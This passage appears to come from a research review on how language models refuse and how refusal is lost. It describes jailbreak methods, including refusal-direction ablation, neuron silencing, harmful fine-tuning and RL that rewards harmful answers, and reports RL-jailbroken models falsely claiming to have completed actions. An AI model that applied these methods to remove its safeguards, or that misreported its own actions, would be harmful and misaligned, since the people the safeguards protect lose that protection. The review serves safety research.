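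The basic idea may still be right. Base models do tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has the most to change in the model's predictions for the first tokens. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) model a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here the state is the text so far. They treat refusal as the extreme case of this persistence, an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves, and calculate how much fine-tuning would make refusal nearly absorbing.

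Kao and colleagues assume that each step of fine-tuning adds a small correction to the table of transition probabilities. In their example, the probability of staying in the refusal state is 0.7 at first, 0.773 after one step and 0.839 after two. Without rescaling, the corrections would push it past 1 at the sixth step, so they rescale the table in their numerical experiments. They also choose corrections that favour refusal from the start. The calculation describes what lasting refusal would look like, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to produce it.

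Real refusals are far from absorbing. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT, continue. In more than 75 percent of cases, the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, and even ten inserted tokens were often enough to have this effect. The models seem to continue whatever came most recently, even after a long refusal. This fits autoregressive consistency and the other explanations equally well, because models aren't trained to resist harmful text in the middle of a refusal.

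### One set of weights for every position

Young's result for small λ assumes that each position has its own adjustable parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can change what the model does at the five-hundredth token.

Suppose a single weight adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing at every position. The base model refuses at the first token with probability 0.3 and turns back later with probability 0.01. If training on the first token alone raises the shared weight by 5, the probability of refusing at the first token rises to 0.98. The probability of turning back later rises to 0.60, the same as with the recovery penalty, even though the later position contributed no gradient.

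Young addresses this problem in an appendix. Because the weights are shared across positions, training on early tokens can also change late predictions, so the KL divergence past the harm horizon can be above zero. Young argues that these changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that an aligned model will be about as likely as its base version to switch to refusing late in a harmful answer.

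The argument doesn't support that prediction. Past the horizon, harm no longer varies with the next token, so it is uncorrelated with any change. The proof would hold even if the aligned model switched to a refusal every time. It shows only that switching at that point can't improve the harm score. A refusal could still be useful if it stopped further dangerous details.

Some evidence suggests that late predictions do change. The KL divergence measured by Bach and colleagues fell later in the response, but only to about 0.5. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that introduces the training data in stages. But DPO trains directly on complete rejected answers, so these late tokens may have had gradients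 of their own. Making one harmful token less likely also doesn't necessarily make a refusal more likely.

The assistant-header experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing whether the same weights can produce refusals both early and late in a response. Inserting a header often brought back refusals even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, so what the model had learned to do at the start of a response evidently also worked much later.

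Zhang and colleagues also compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at inserted headers and at the last token the model had written. As the response progressed, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate at the header and harder to separate at the last written token. The surrounding text therefore seems to matter more than the position. Without the header, the same weights produced almost no refusals at that depth, so they don't shift the log-odds equally everywhere, as in the example above.

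### Telling the explanations apart

Bach and colleagues offer a further explanation. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes to few predictions besides its own, and Bach and colleagues expect its signal to weaken as it passes through a longer context. This should happen in any kind of text, and the KL divergence does also fall in harmless responses. The explanations make different predictions about where gradients are weak and what would make alignment deeper:

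| Explanation | Where training has little effect | What should make alignment deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is already certain (Young) | Wherever the next token can't change the harm score | A separate penalty for failing to turn back |
| The text is predictable (Lyu and colleagues) | Wherever the model already predicts the training response | Training on text that the model can't predict, such as a refusal after a harmful opening |
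| Openings are missing (Qi and colleagues) | After any opening that training never includes | Adding harmful openings, even with the same loss |
| The signal fades (Bach and colleagues) | Late in any response, harmful or not | Giving late tokens more weight in the loss |

Some of these explanations apply to different stages of training. Young's harm term belongs to RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning has no harm score and trains the model on every token of a refusal, so predictability is more relevant there. DPO's training pairs include complete harmful answers, so it should matter less if the model rarely writes harmful openings itself.

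Young's explanation also overlaps with that of Lyu and colleagues. A token that the model predicts with near certainty can't resolve much uncertainty about harm, so under both explanations its gradient should be weak. The explanations differ for tokens that are hard to predict but unrelated to harm, such as the exact wording of a polite explanation after a refusal. Refusals probably contain many such tokens, since the measured probabilities are only around 0.5.

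An experiment could use this difference by adding an unpredictable but harmless sentence, such as a random fact about birds, to the end of each refusal. That sentence should produce large gradients in supervised fine-tuning, as Lyu and colleagues would expect, but none from the harm term in RLHF, as Young would expect. The experiment could also make the harm score depend on something late in the response. If late gradients then grew while the text stayed equally predictable, certainty about harm would better explain why RLHF changes mainly the first tokens.

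Testing the effect of missing openings would require two training runs with the same loss and number of tokens, only one of which included harmful openings. If including them was enough to make refusals deeper, neither the harm horizon nor a fading signal could be the main obstacle.

To test whether shared weights spread the effect of training to later tokens, Young suggests measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of turning back at many positions. Both models would have to continue the same harmful openings, because the base model may already turn back some of the time. If the aligned model's late predictions differed from the base model's but it turned back no more often, Young's prediction would be correct. If the aligned model turned back more often without having trained on harmful openings, the effect of training on the first tokens must have spread to later ones through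 shared weights.

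## What happens inside the model when it refuses or stops refusing

Outputs and gradients show when a model stops refusing, but many internal changes could produce the same behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for those changes in the model's activations. If a small mechanism controls refusal, they should be able to find it and turn it off without impairing the model's other abilities.

### Finding refusal in activations

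At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. One way to look for refusal is to average the activations for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the averages were (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference of means would be (3, 0), so the two sets would differ, on average, only in the first activation.

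Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it. They often report the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

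Interventions can test whether a direction or component causes refusal. Ablation removes a direction or component, and steering adds a direction. Patching copies activations from one run into another, for example from a model that refuses into one that complies, to see whether the second model then refuses. These tests can mislead, because a large intervention may break the model, and other components sometimes compensate for a small one.

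### A single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations could control refusal. They found this direction in each of several chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the researchers removed the direction from their activations, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

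Lee, Lee and colleagues reproduced the result in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). Removing the direction reduced refusal rates from 92–99 percent to 2–6 percent, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

A direction differs from a component because every layer can add to it and read from it. The refusal direction, one among thousands, might carry the result of a computation that involves much of the network. If so, removing it would stop refusal without showing that the computation is small.

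The result also doesn't hold equally well in every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one direction reduced refusal from 57.5 percent to zero in an OLMo model and from 100 percent to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in a Llama model. The experiment edited a single layer, so Llama's other layers may have restored the direction. Llama may also use more than one direction for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, describe refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, with the difference of means running along its axis.

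Safety training seems to create the refusal direction, or at least change it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing the aligned model's own refusal direction made it comply with a request, while removing the direction computed from its base version had no effect. This is only one example, but it fits the paper's wider conclusion that the two versions represent refusal differently.

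### Refusals and warnings

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) looked for individual neurons that control refusal. It silenced 0.1 percent of the activations in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The refusal rate fell from 87 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 90 to 34 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 90 to 58 percent in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The answers remained coherent, and the paper concludes that the silenced activations control whether a model that is able to answer refuses instead.

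The paper's second measure fits that conclusion less well. Another language model rated the responses on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (compliance), and these ratings rose by an average of 31 percent in the Qwen models but only 6 percent in the Llama models. Apparently, many of the Llama responses that no longer counted as refusals still didn't help the user much.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B by how strongly each affected the gap between the logits of refusal openings and compliant openings. Silencing the top 50, out of about 350,000, reduced the gap by 64 percent on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57 percent on 200 new ones. Silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

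Liu and colleagues then tested the model on 520 harmful requests with the 50 neurons silenced. In 296 cases, the response changed from a standard refusal to a warning, such as that the request was illegal and unethical. Another 96 responses became unclear, and the model complied with only 3 requests, each time with a disclaimer. They conclude that the neurons control the wording of a refusal, while a more robust tendency to warn about harm comes from pretraining.

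If so, the thin part of refusal is only a template, and removing it leaves most of the model's tendency to decline in place. But some of the 96 unclear responses engaged with the request while hedging, so they can't all count as declining. A smaller test is also hard to reconcile with the large one. The model had refused 14 of the 16 requests used to find the neurons, and silencing the same 50 neurons made it comply with 12 of those 14. This test covered only the first 60 tokens of each response, so some of those answers might have turned into warnings later.

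Pretraining probably doesn't account for all the warnings either. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the base version of the related model Qwen3-8B, 33 percent of its responses to harmful requests were harmful. Some of those requests used jailbreak techniques, which may have raised the rate, but Qwen3-4B's rate of 3 in 520 is so much lower that some of its caution probably came from safety training.

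Results for other models varied widely. Silencing 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, silencing had no effect, regardless of the number of neurons. Even within Qwen3-4B, refusal doesn't depend on a single set of neurons. The neurons that mattered most for requests about suicide overlapped only partly with the general set, and silencing the general set changed the responses to 7 of 17 such requests from unclear to refusals.

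### How training shapes the circuit

Some of this variation comes from how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that explained each safety decision before the response, and ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully and the percentage of harmless requests that they wrongly refused.

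| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: wrong refusals | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

In all three model families, the refusal directions produced by ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless activations peaked in a band of layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

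In Gemma, patching individual components showed that all those tested contributed similarly to refusal after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO. Steering one attention head after ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the model's behaviour, probably because the others compensated. After training with reasoning, a few MLP blocks had most of the effect. In Llama, patching showed that the most influential component after ordinary fine-tuning was an attention head that worked against refusal. Its effect was weaker after the other two kinds of training.

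Refusal can therefore be compact in one model and redundant in another. The difference could come from the training method or from the number of prompts, since ORPO used about 11,000 and the other two methods used 20,000. The measurements were also somewhat noisy. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, 7 percent of the harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether pushing activations towards refusal damaged general knowledge. Accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 35.5 percent to zero in the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama model but stayed between 53 and 55 percent in the corresponding Gemma model. Refusal and general knowledge seem to share some activations in Llama, although the same steering strength may push one model much harder than another.

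### Recognising harm without refusing

The direction found by taking a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or both, because the harmful requests are also the ones an aligned model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

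Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. The activations seem to represent harm at the earlier point and the decision to refuse at the later one.

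To test whether the harm and refusal directions differ, researchers asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, steering along it should have changed the answer too.

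Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. *HARC*, a 2026 defence, builds on this separation by training the harm and refusal directions to act together.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result in six aligned models from four families. They trained a probe on each original model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning had almost eliminated refusal. Its AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.995. A classifier that used only the words in the requests scored about 0.84, so vocabulary alone could explain much of the probe's performance. However, the probe did better than this classifier in 67 of 72 tests.

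After fine-tuning, however, the probe's original cutoff classified at most 60 percent of requests correctly in 49 of the 72 tests, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests had shifted together. The two kinds of request could still be told apart, but not reliably with the old cutoff. If refusal depends on such a cutoff, a similar shift could disable refusal without erasing the model's ability to recognise harm.

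The ability to recognise harmful requests seems to come mostly from pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained separate probes on three base models and their aligned versions. The AUROC was between 0.907 and 0.944 in the base models and between 0.946 and 0.976 in the aligned ones. A jailbroken model may therefore still recognise harmful requests even if it has kept little of its safety training.

### Refusal lost at the end of reasoning

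Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can track refusal over a longer stretch of text. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the thinking. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed about as high as in better-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which form a fixed marker that ends the thinking. The better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

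Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Silencing 3 percent of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent. So something in these models actively suppresses refusal, whereas in the usual version of the gate account, jailbreaking turns off a switch.

The probe's high scores during the thinking may mean only that the model recognised the harm throughout, without ever moving towards refusal. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, so it could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the model did.

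A small amount of further training also repaired these models. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 32.0 and 31.2 percent of the requests in one test. Training on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops reduced these rates to 5.0 and 3.0 percent, close to the 2.5 and 1.0 percent reached by training on all 40,000. Like other cases of quick recovery, this suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

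### Where fine-tuning does its damage

Lee and colleagues used patching to find where harmful fine-tuning breaks refusal. They fine-tuned their six aligned models on 5 to 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, refusal fell from above 90 percent to at most 6 percent. They then ran each original model and its damaged version on the same text. In each run, they replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's and let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation.

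In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 12 raised the refusal rate to at most 5 percent. Patching at layer 15 raised it to between 77 and 91 percent, and patching at layer 18 to between 90 and 93 percent, almost the same as in the original model. By the middle of the network, the original activations evidently contain nearly everything needed for a refusal, and the damaged upper layers can still use them to produce one. In the other five models, this jump in refusal came between 47 and 81 percent of the way through the network.

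Patching in activations from a harmless request restored almost no refusals at any layer. In the middle layers, activations from a different harmful request restored about half as many refusals as those from the matching request, and near the end of the network they restored nearly as many. The patched activations therefore carried information about harm and, in the middle layers, also about the particular request.

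These results suggest that refusal depends on the lower and middle layers, but freezing those layers did not preserve it. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama and repeating the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to 1 percent or less, and the layer at which patching restored it moved from 15 to 27 or 28.

Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. The damage moved only when the frozen layers included its original location. Patching activations in the other direction, from the damaged model into the original, confirmed the new location. At layer 28, this reduced the original model's refusal rate from at least 93 percent to zero. Activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 78 percent or more.

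Freezing also failed in the other five models, whose refusal rates ended between 0 and 4 percent. The transition was two to nine layers above the frozen part. In some of these models, the transition was already close to the top of that part before the freeze, so Llama provides the clearest evidence that the damage moved.

Evidently, refusal can be lost in places other than the one where patching recovers it. This rules out a simple version of the gate account in which refusal sits at one fixed depth. Refusal could still depend on a thin signal that passes through many layers, because fine-tuning could interrupt that signal at any of them.

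Breaking refusal in the upper layers took more training. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model still refused between 91 and 96 percent of requests, while the unfrozen one refused at most 5 percent. By 25 examples, the protection had collapsed. Freezing also made the responses less harmful, even though the models no longer refused. Across the six models, the share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7 to 30 percent, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. These warnings resemble the ones Qwen3-4B gave when an intervention removed its standard refusal.

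Lee and colleagues also measured how concentrated the damage was by splitting each change in the weights into independent directions, ordered by size. After short fine-tuning, removing the two largest directions restored refusal to between 76 and 100 percent in four models, while removing two random directions never raised it above 26 percent. Longer training made this repair less effective on Llama, where refusal recovered to 85 percent after one pass through the data but only 34 percent after eight. The repair failed completely when the researchers deliberately trained the model to spread the damage across more directions. Fine-tuning can therefore break refusal through either a compact or a diffuse change to the weights.

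In OLMo-2-13B, a single direction of the patch restored at least 89 percent as much refusal as the full patch, but in Llama it restored only 0 to 39 percent as much, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning. All these experiments used one collection of harmful examples and one kind of training, so other kinds of jailbreak might disrupt refusal elsewhere in the model.

### Three kinds of jailbroken model

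*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three ways of jailbreaking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kabir and Tiganj fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful answers, trained another with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and removed the refusal direction from a third. All three became almost equally harmful, scoring near the maximum of 5, but the side effects differed a lot.

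| Model | Maths accuracy, Qwen | Maths accuracy, Llama | Accepts invented entities, Qwen | Accepts invented entities, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 76.9 | 60.8 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 74.6 | 2.4 | 96.8 | 98.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 77.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Refusal direction removed | 84.7 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 12.5 |

The last two columns give the percentage of questions about things that don't exist for which the model made up an answer. Reinforcement learning preserved the models' maths ability but made them accept almost any request, and they even claimed to have completed actions they couldn't carry out. Kabir and Tiganj then briefly rewarded the models for admitting when a request was impossible. False acceptance fell to 78.8 percent in Qwen and 2.0 percent in Llama, but the models remained about as willing to comply with harmful requests.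 Learning to comply with everything evidently affected more than refusal, but false acceptance could then be reduced without restoring refusal.

The models trained with reinforcement learning could still identify harmful requests. When asked whether a request violated safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, they gave nearly the same ratings as the original models. The fine-tuned models' ratings collapsed, but that may reflect general damage, since a model that can solve only 2.4 percent of school maths problems may also struggle to answer questions about policy.

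Asking the models to think about safety before responding tested whether this recognition could still affect behaviour. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the request lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. In the fine-tuned models, it lowered the score from 4.8 to 4.1 for Qwen and from 4.9 to 2.5 for Llama. Only the fine-tuned Qwen barely responded to the request, although Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models in general this way. The fine-tuned Llama improved slightly more than the Llama trained with reinforcement learning.

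Adding back the original refusal direction restored most refusals in the models that had lost only that direction. It restored some refusals after reinforcement learning and very few after fine-tuning. Refusal can therefore fail because a signal is missing, because the signal no longer controls behaviour, or because the activations have changed so much that restoring one direction isn't enough.

The comparison was not fully controlled. Kabir and Tiganj ran each kind of training once, with different learning rates and numbers of updates. They also had to fine-tune models for longer to make them as harmful as the ones trained with reinforcement learning, and the extra training did more damage. Lighter fine-tuning might have left a model much closer to the original.

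Models that comply equally with harmful requests can still differ internally. Ham and colleagues measured the Safety Gradient Score in a model jailbroken by fine-tuning on harmful answers, so their near-zero result may not apply to models jailbroken in other ways.

### Whether the capability survives

The models trained with reinforcement learning provide good evidence that harmful capability survives refusal training. Their training data contained harmful requests but no answers to copy, so most of the content of their answers must have come from earlier training. Training on eight requests from one category of harm produced average harmfulness scores of about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories, which would be very hard to explain if the training had taught new knowledge.

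Kabir and Tiganj also checked whether the compliant answers contained valid harmful content, since a model can comply and still give a wrong answer. In Llama, 82 percent of the compliant answers passed after reinforcement learning, 77 percent after removal of the refusal direction, and 67 percent after fine-tuning. The original model's rate was 93 percent, but it complied with only 23 percent of the requests. The requests it answered were probably easier or milder, so the difference doesn't show how much capability the jailbroken models lost.

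In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless subjects with known answers. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to refuse questions about maths or biology. The models learned to refuse about 95 percent of school maths problems. The researchers then broke the refusals in several ways and compared the models' accuracy with that of the original models, which had never learned to refuse these subjects.

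They define the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

and count only questions that the jailbroken model answers. A tax of zero means that refusal training and the jailbreak together cost nothing. The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9 percent of the maths problems and answered 79.2 percent of the biology questions correctly.

Fine-tuning the models to answer again largely preserved this accuracy in both subjects, so learning to refuse had done little lasting damage to the underlying ability. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy much more. One that repeatedly rewrites the request cut maths accuracy by 91 percent in a model instructed to refuse, equivalent to a fall from 93.9 percent to about 8 percent. Other methods recovered nearly full accuracy from the same model, so it still had the ability and the rewriting must have interfered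 with its use.

This is what the gate account predicts, but the fine-tuning test used correct answers from the same subject, so it could have retaught some of what refusal training had removed. Prompting a model with many examples of answered questions also largely preserved accuracy, without changing the model's weights. But the researchers highlight that result for models that had only been instructed to refuse, whose weights had never changed. A cleaner test would train a model to refuse maths and then restore its answers using examples from an unrelated subject.

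Learning to refuse maths may also differ from real safety training, which lasts longer and covers many more subjects. Nikolić and colleagues tested existing safety training by rewording maths problems to sound dangerous, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 93 percent of them. Jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26 percent compared with problems reworded in a harmless but equally strange way. The jailbreaks also changed the prompts, so the new wording may have caused the loss, as it apparently did in Llama. School maths is also very common in pretraining data, and a model might lose rare technical details more easily than such a familiar skill.

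## Relearning speed after unlearning, distillation and data filtering

When a capability comes back after further training, as maths did in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the training may have retaught it. Measuring relearning speed can reduce this uncertainty. If a model recovers material much faster than a similar model could learn it for the first time, it must have kept something.

Most of this work concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or skills from a model. Refusal training has a less ambitious goal, since it only needs to change what the model outputs. If knowledge returns quickly even after training designed to remove it, refusal training probably removes little.

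### Why relearning needs a control

Suppose a developer trains a model to forget 1,000 facts, and its accuracy on four-option questions about them drops from 80 to 25 percent, the level of guessing. Retraining on the facts brings accuracy back to 70 percent in 50 steps. That sounds fast, but the facts may just be easy to learn. To find out, the developer needs a control, which is a model with the same general training that never saw the facts. The saving is then

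1 − (steps for the unlearned model / steps for the control)

If the control takes 2,000 steps to reach 70 percent and the unlearned model takes 50, the saving is 97.5 percent, and the unlearned model almost certainly still had the facts. If the control takes 60 steps, the saving is 17 percent, and the unlearned model may have kept only a general head start. If the control also takes 50 steps, there is no evidence that anything survived.

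Controls like this are rare because they require training a second model without the material. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) identifies the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with using relearning time as a measure of unlearning. Slow relearning can also be misleading, since some methods make fine-tuning harder without removing any information.

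### A lost first language

The cleanest control comes from a speech recognition study. People adopted abroad as young children often forget their first language completely but relearn its sounds unusually fast as adults. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by training models on one language and then switching abruptly to another.

One group of models learned German first and then French. The researchers measured how often a model correctly predicted the next piece of a transcript from the audio and the preceding text. Within 4,000 training updates of the switch to French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent. It was 25.4 percent when they replaced the processed audio with shuffled input, so by then the models were using almost no information from German speech. Accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6 percent, about the same as the 93.7 percent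 of a model trained only on French.

When the researchers retrained the models on German, those that had once known it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8 percent fewer than models that had learned English before French. The comparison with the English-first models is convincing because they had also switched languages once and differed only in which language they had lost.

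Unrelated training alone can speed up learning a lot. When the German-trained models first switched to French, they reached 80 percent accuracy in 30 percent fewer steps than models learning French from scratch. The speedup would be even larger for an unlearned language model compared with an untrained network, so that comparison would make nearly every subject seem to have survived unlearning.

To find out which layers retained the effects of training on German, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers. They write in one part of the paper that it disappeared and in another that it was significantly reduced, so it isn't clear that those layers account for all of it. The earliest layers process basic features of sound, before the model distinguishes the consonants and vowels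 of a language. The German-first models had probably kept a slight advantage in processing German sounds but very little knowledge of the language itself.

A saving of 14 percent therefore shows that something survived, but not necessarily the capability itself. The gate account predicts a much larger saving, like the 97.5 percent in the invented example, because all of the knowledge should still be there. In addition, the speech models lost German through ordinary training on another language, not through training to hide it, so their small saving doesn't tell us how much to expect after unlearning or refusal training.

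### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger found a way to test for surviving knowledge without measuring speed. They start from a strict definition of removal. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it. The mutual information between the weights and the answer would be zero, meaning that the weights contain no information about which answer was correct.

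Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, split the set at random, retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so a model that answers the held-out questions well must still have had the answers in its weights. Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea by retraining a model on half of its old biography questions.

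The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. For each set, the researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They compared three unlearning methods. The first, gradient difference, raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text. The second, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted subject. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They used versions of these methods that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent.

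They define the recovery rate as

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate on facts from pretraining was at least 88 percent for every method. This slightly overstates how much survived, because guessing earns 25 percent on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 79 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

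Making unlearning stronger did little to prevent relearning. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

They also trained a control model on some invented names and birth years, then tested it on others it had never learned. Its highest score across several training runs was 31.2 percent, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birth years didn't reveal the rest. Reporting the highest score probably accounts for part of the excess.

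The results were different when the model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after the other two methods, about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the difference matters for refusal, which is also added late in training. If late additions are generally easier to erase, we should expect refusal to disappear before knowledge from pretraining, even if refusal isn't a small switch.

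In another test, Deeb and Roger made sure the unlearned facts were still in the model. They trained only the first half of the layers on invented birthdays until accuracy reached 98 percent, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35 percent. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent, so this method can detect facts that remain in a model after unlearning.

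Retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to unlearn and testing it on the rest can still miss hidden knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different way, the retraining wouldn't uncover the others, and a low score would wrongly suggest that they were gone. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent parts and teach only some of them. Harmful capability is often a matter of skill, so relearning speed is still the main test for that part.

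### What brings the answers back

Retraining a model on some of the facts it unlearned also restores unrelated ones, possibly because unlearning suppresses a whole type of answer and retraining lifts the suppression from all answers of that type.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) gives evidence for this. The researchers used TOFU, a standard unlearning test with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on the full set and had it unlearn ten of the authors. They wanted to know what further training would make it give those authors' full names again.

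They compared two sets of training data. The first covered the same ten authors but asked about other things, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names, like the test questions, but for different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are, they counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer sentence)

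"Born in Rome" and "born in Oslo", for example, differ in 4 of their 12 characters if we ignore the capital B, so their similarity is 0.67. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, while the other questions about those authors averaged 0.23.

The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more names than questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, a few updates on similarly worded questions restored some of the forgotten names, while many updates on questions about the same authors restored none. This is surprising because questions about the same authors can contain the names the model is supposed to recall. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the author's full name appears in both the question and the answer.

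Yoon and colleagues call the effect syntactic, though their score measures wording more than grammar. They also challenge a conclusion drawn from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that shared topic matters most. The retraining sets in BLUR differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and counted its best result, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, retraining on meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much unlearned knowledge as retraining on descriptions of Harry Potter.

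Filler text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so any knowledge that returned must have been in the model already. But the test scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with the original model's answers. Unlearning can damage a model's writing, so a model that merely started producing normal sentences again might score higher without recalling any facts. The experiment with authors' names avoids this problem because an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name.

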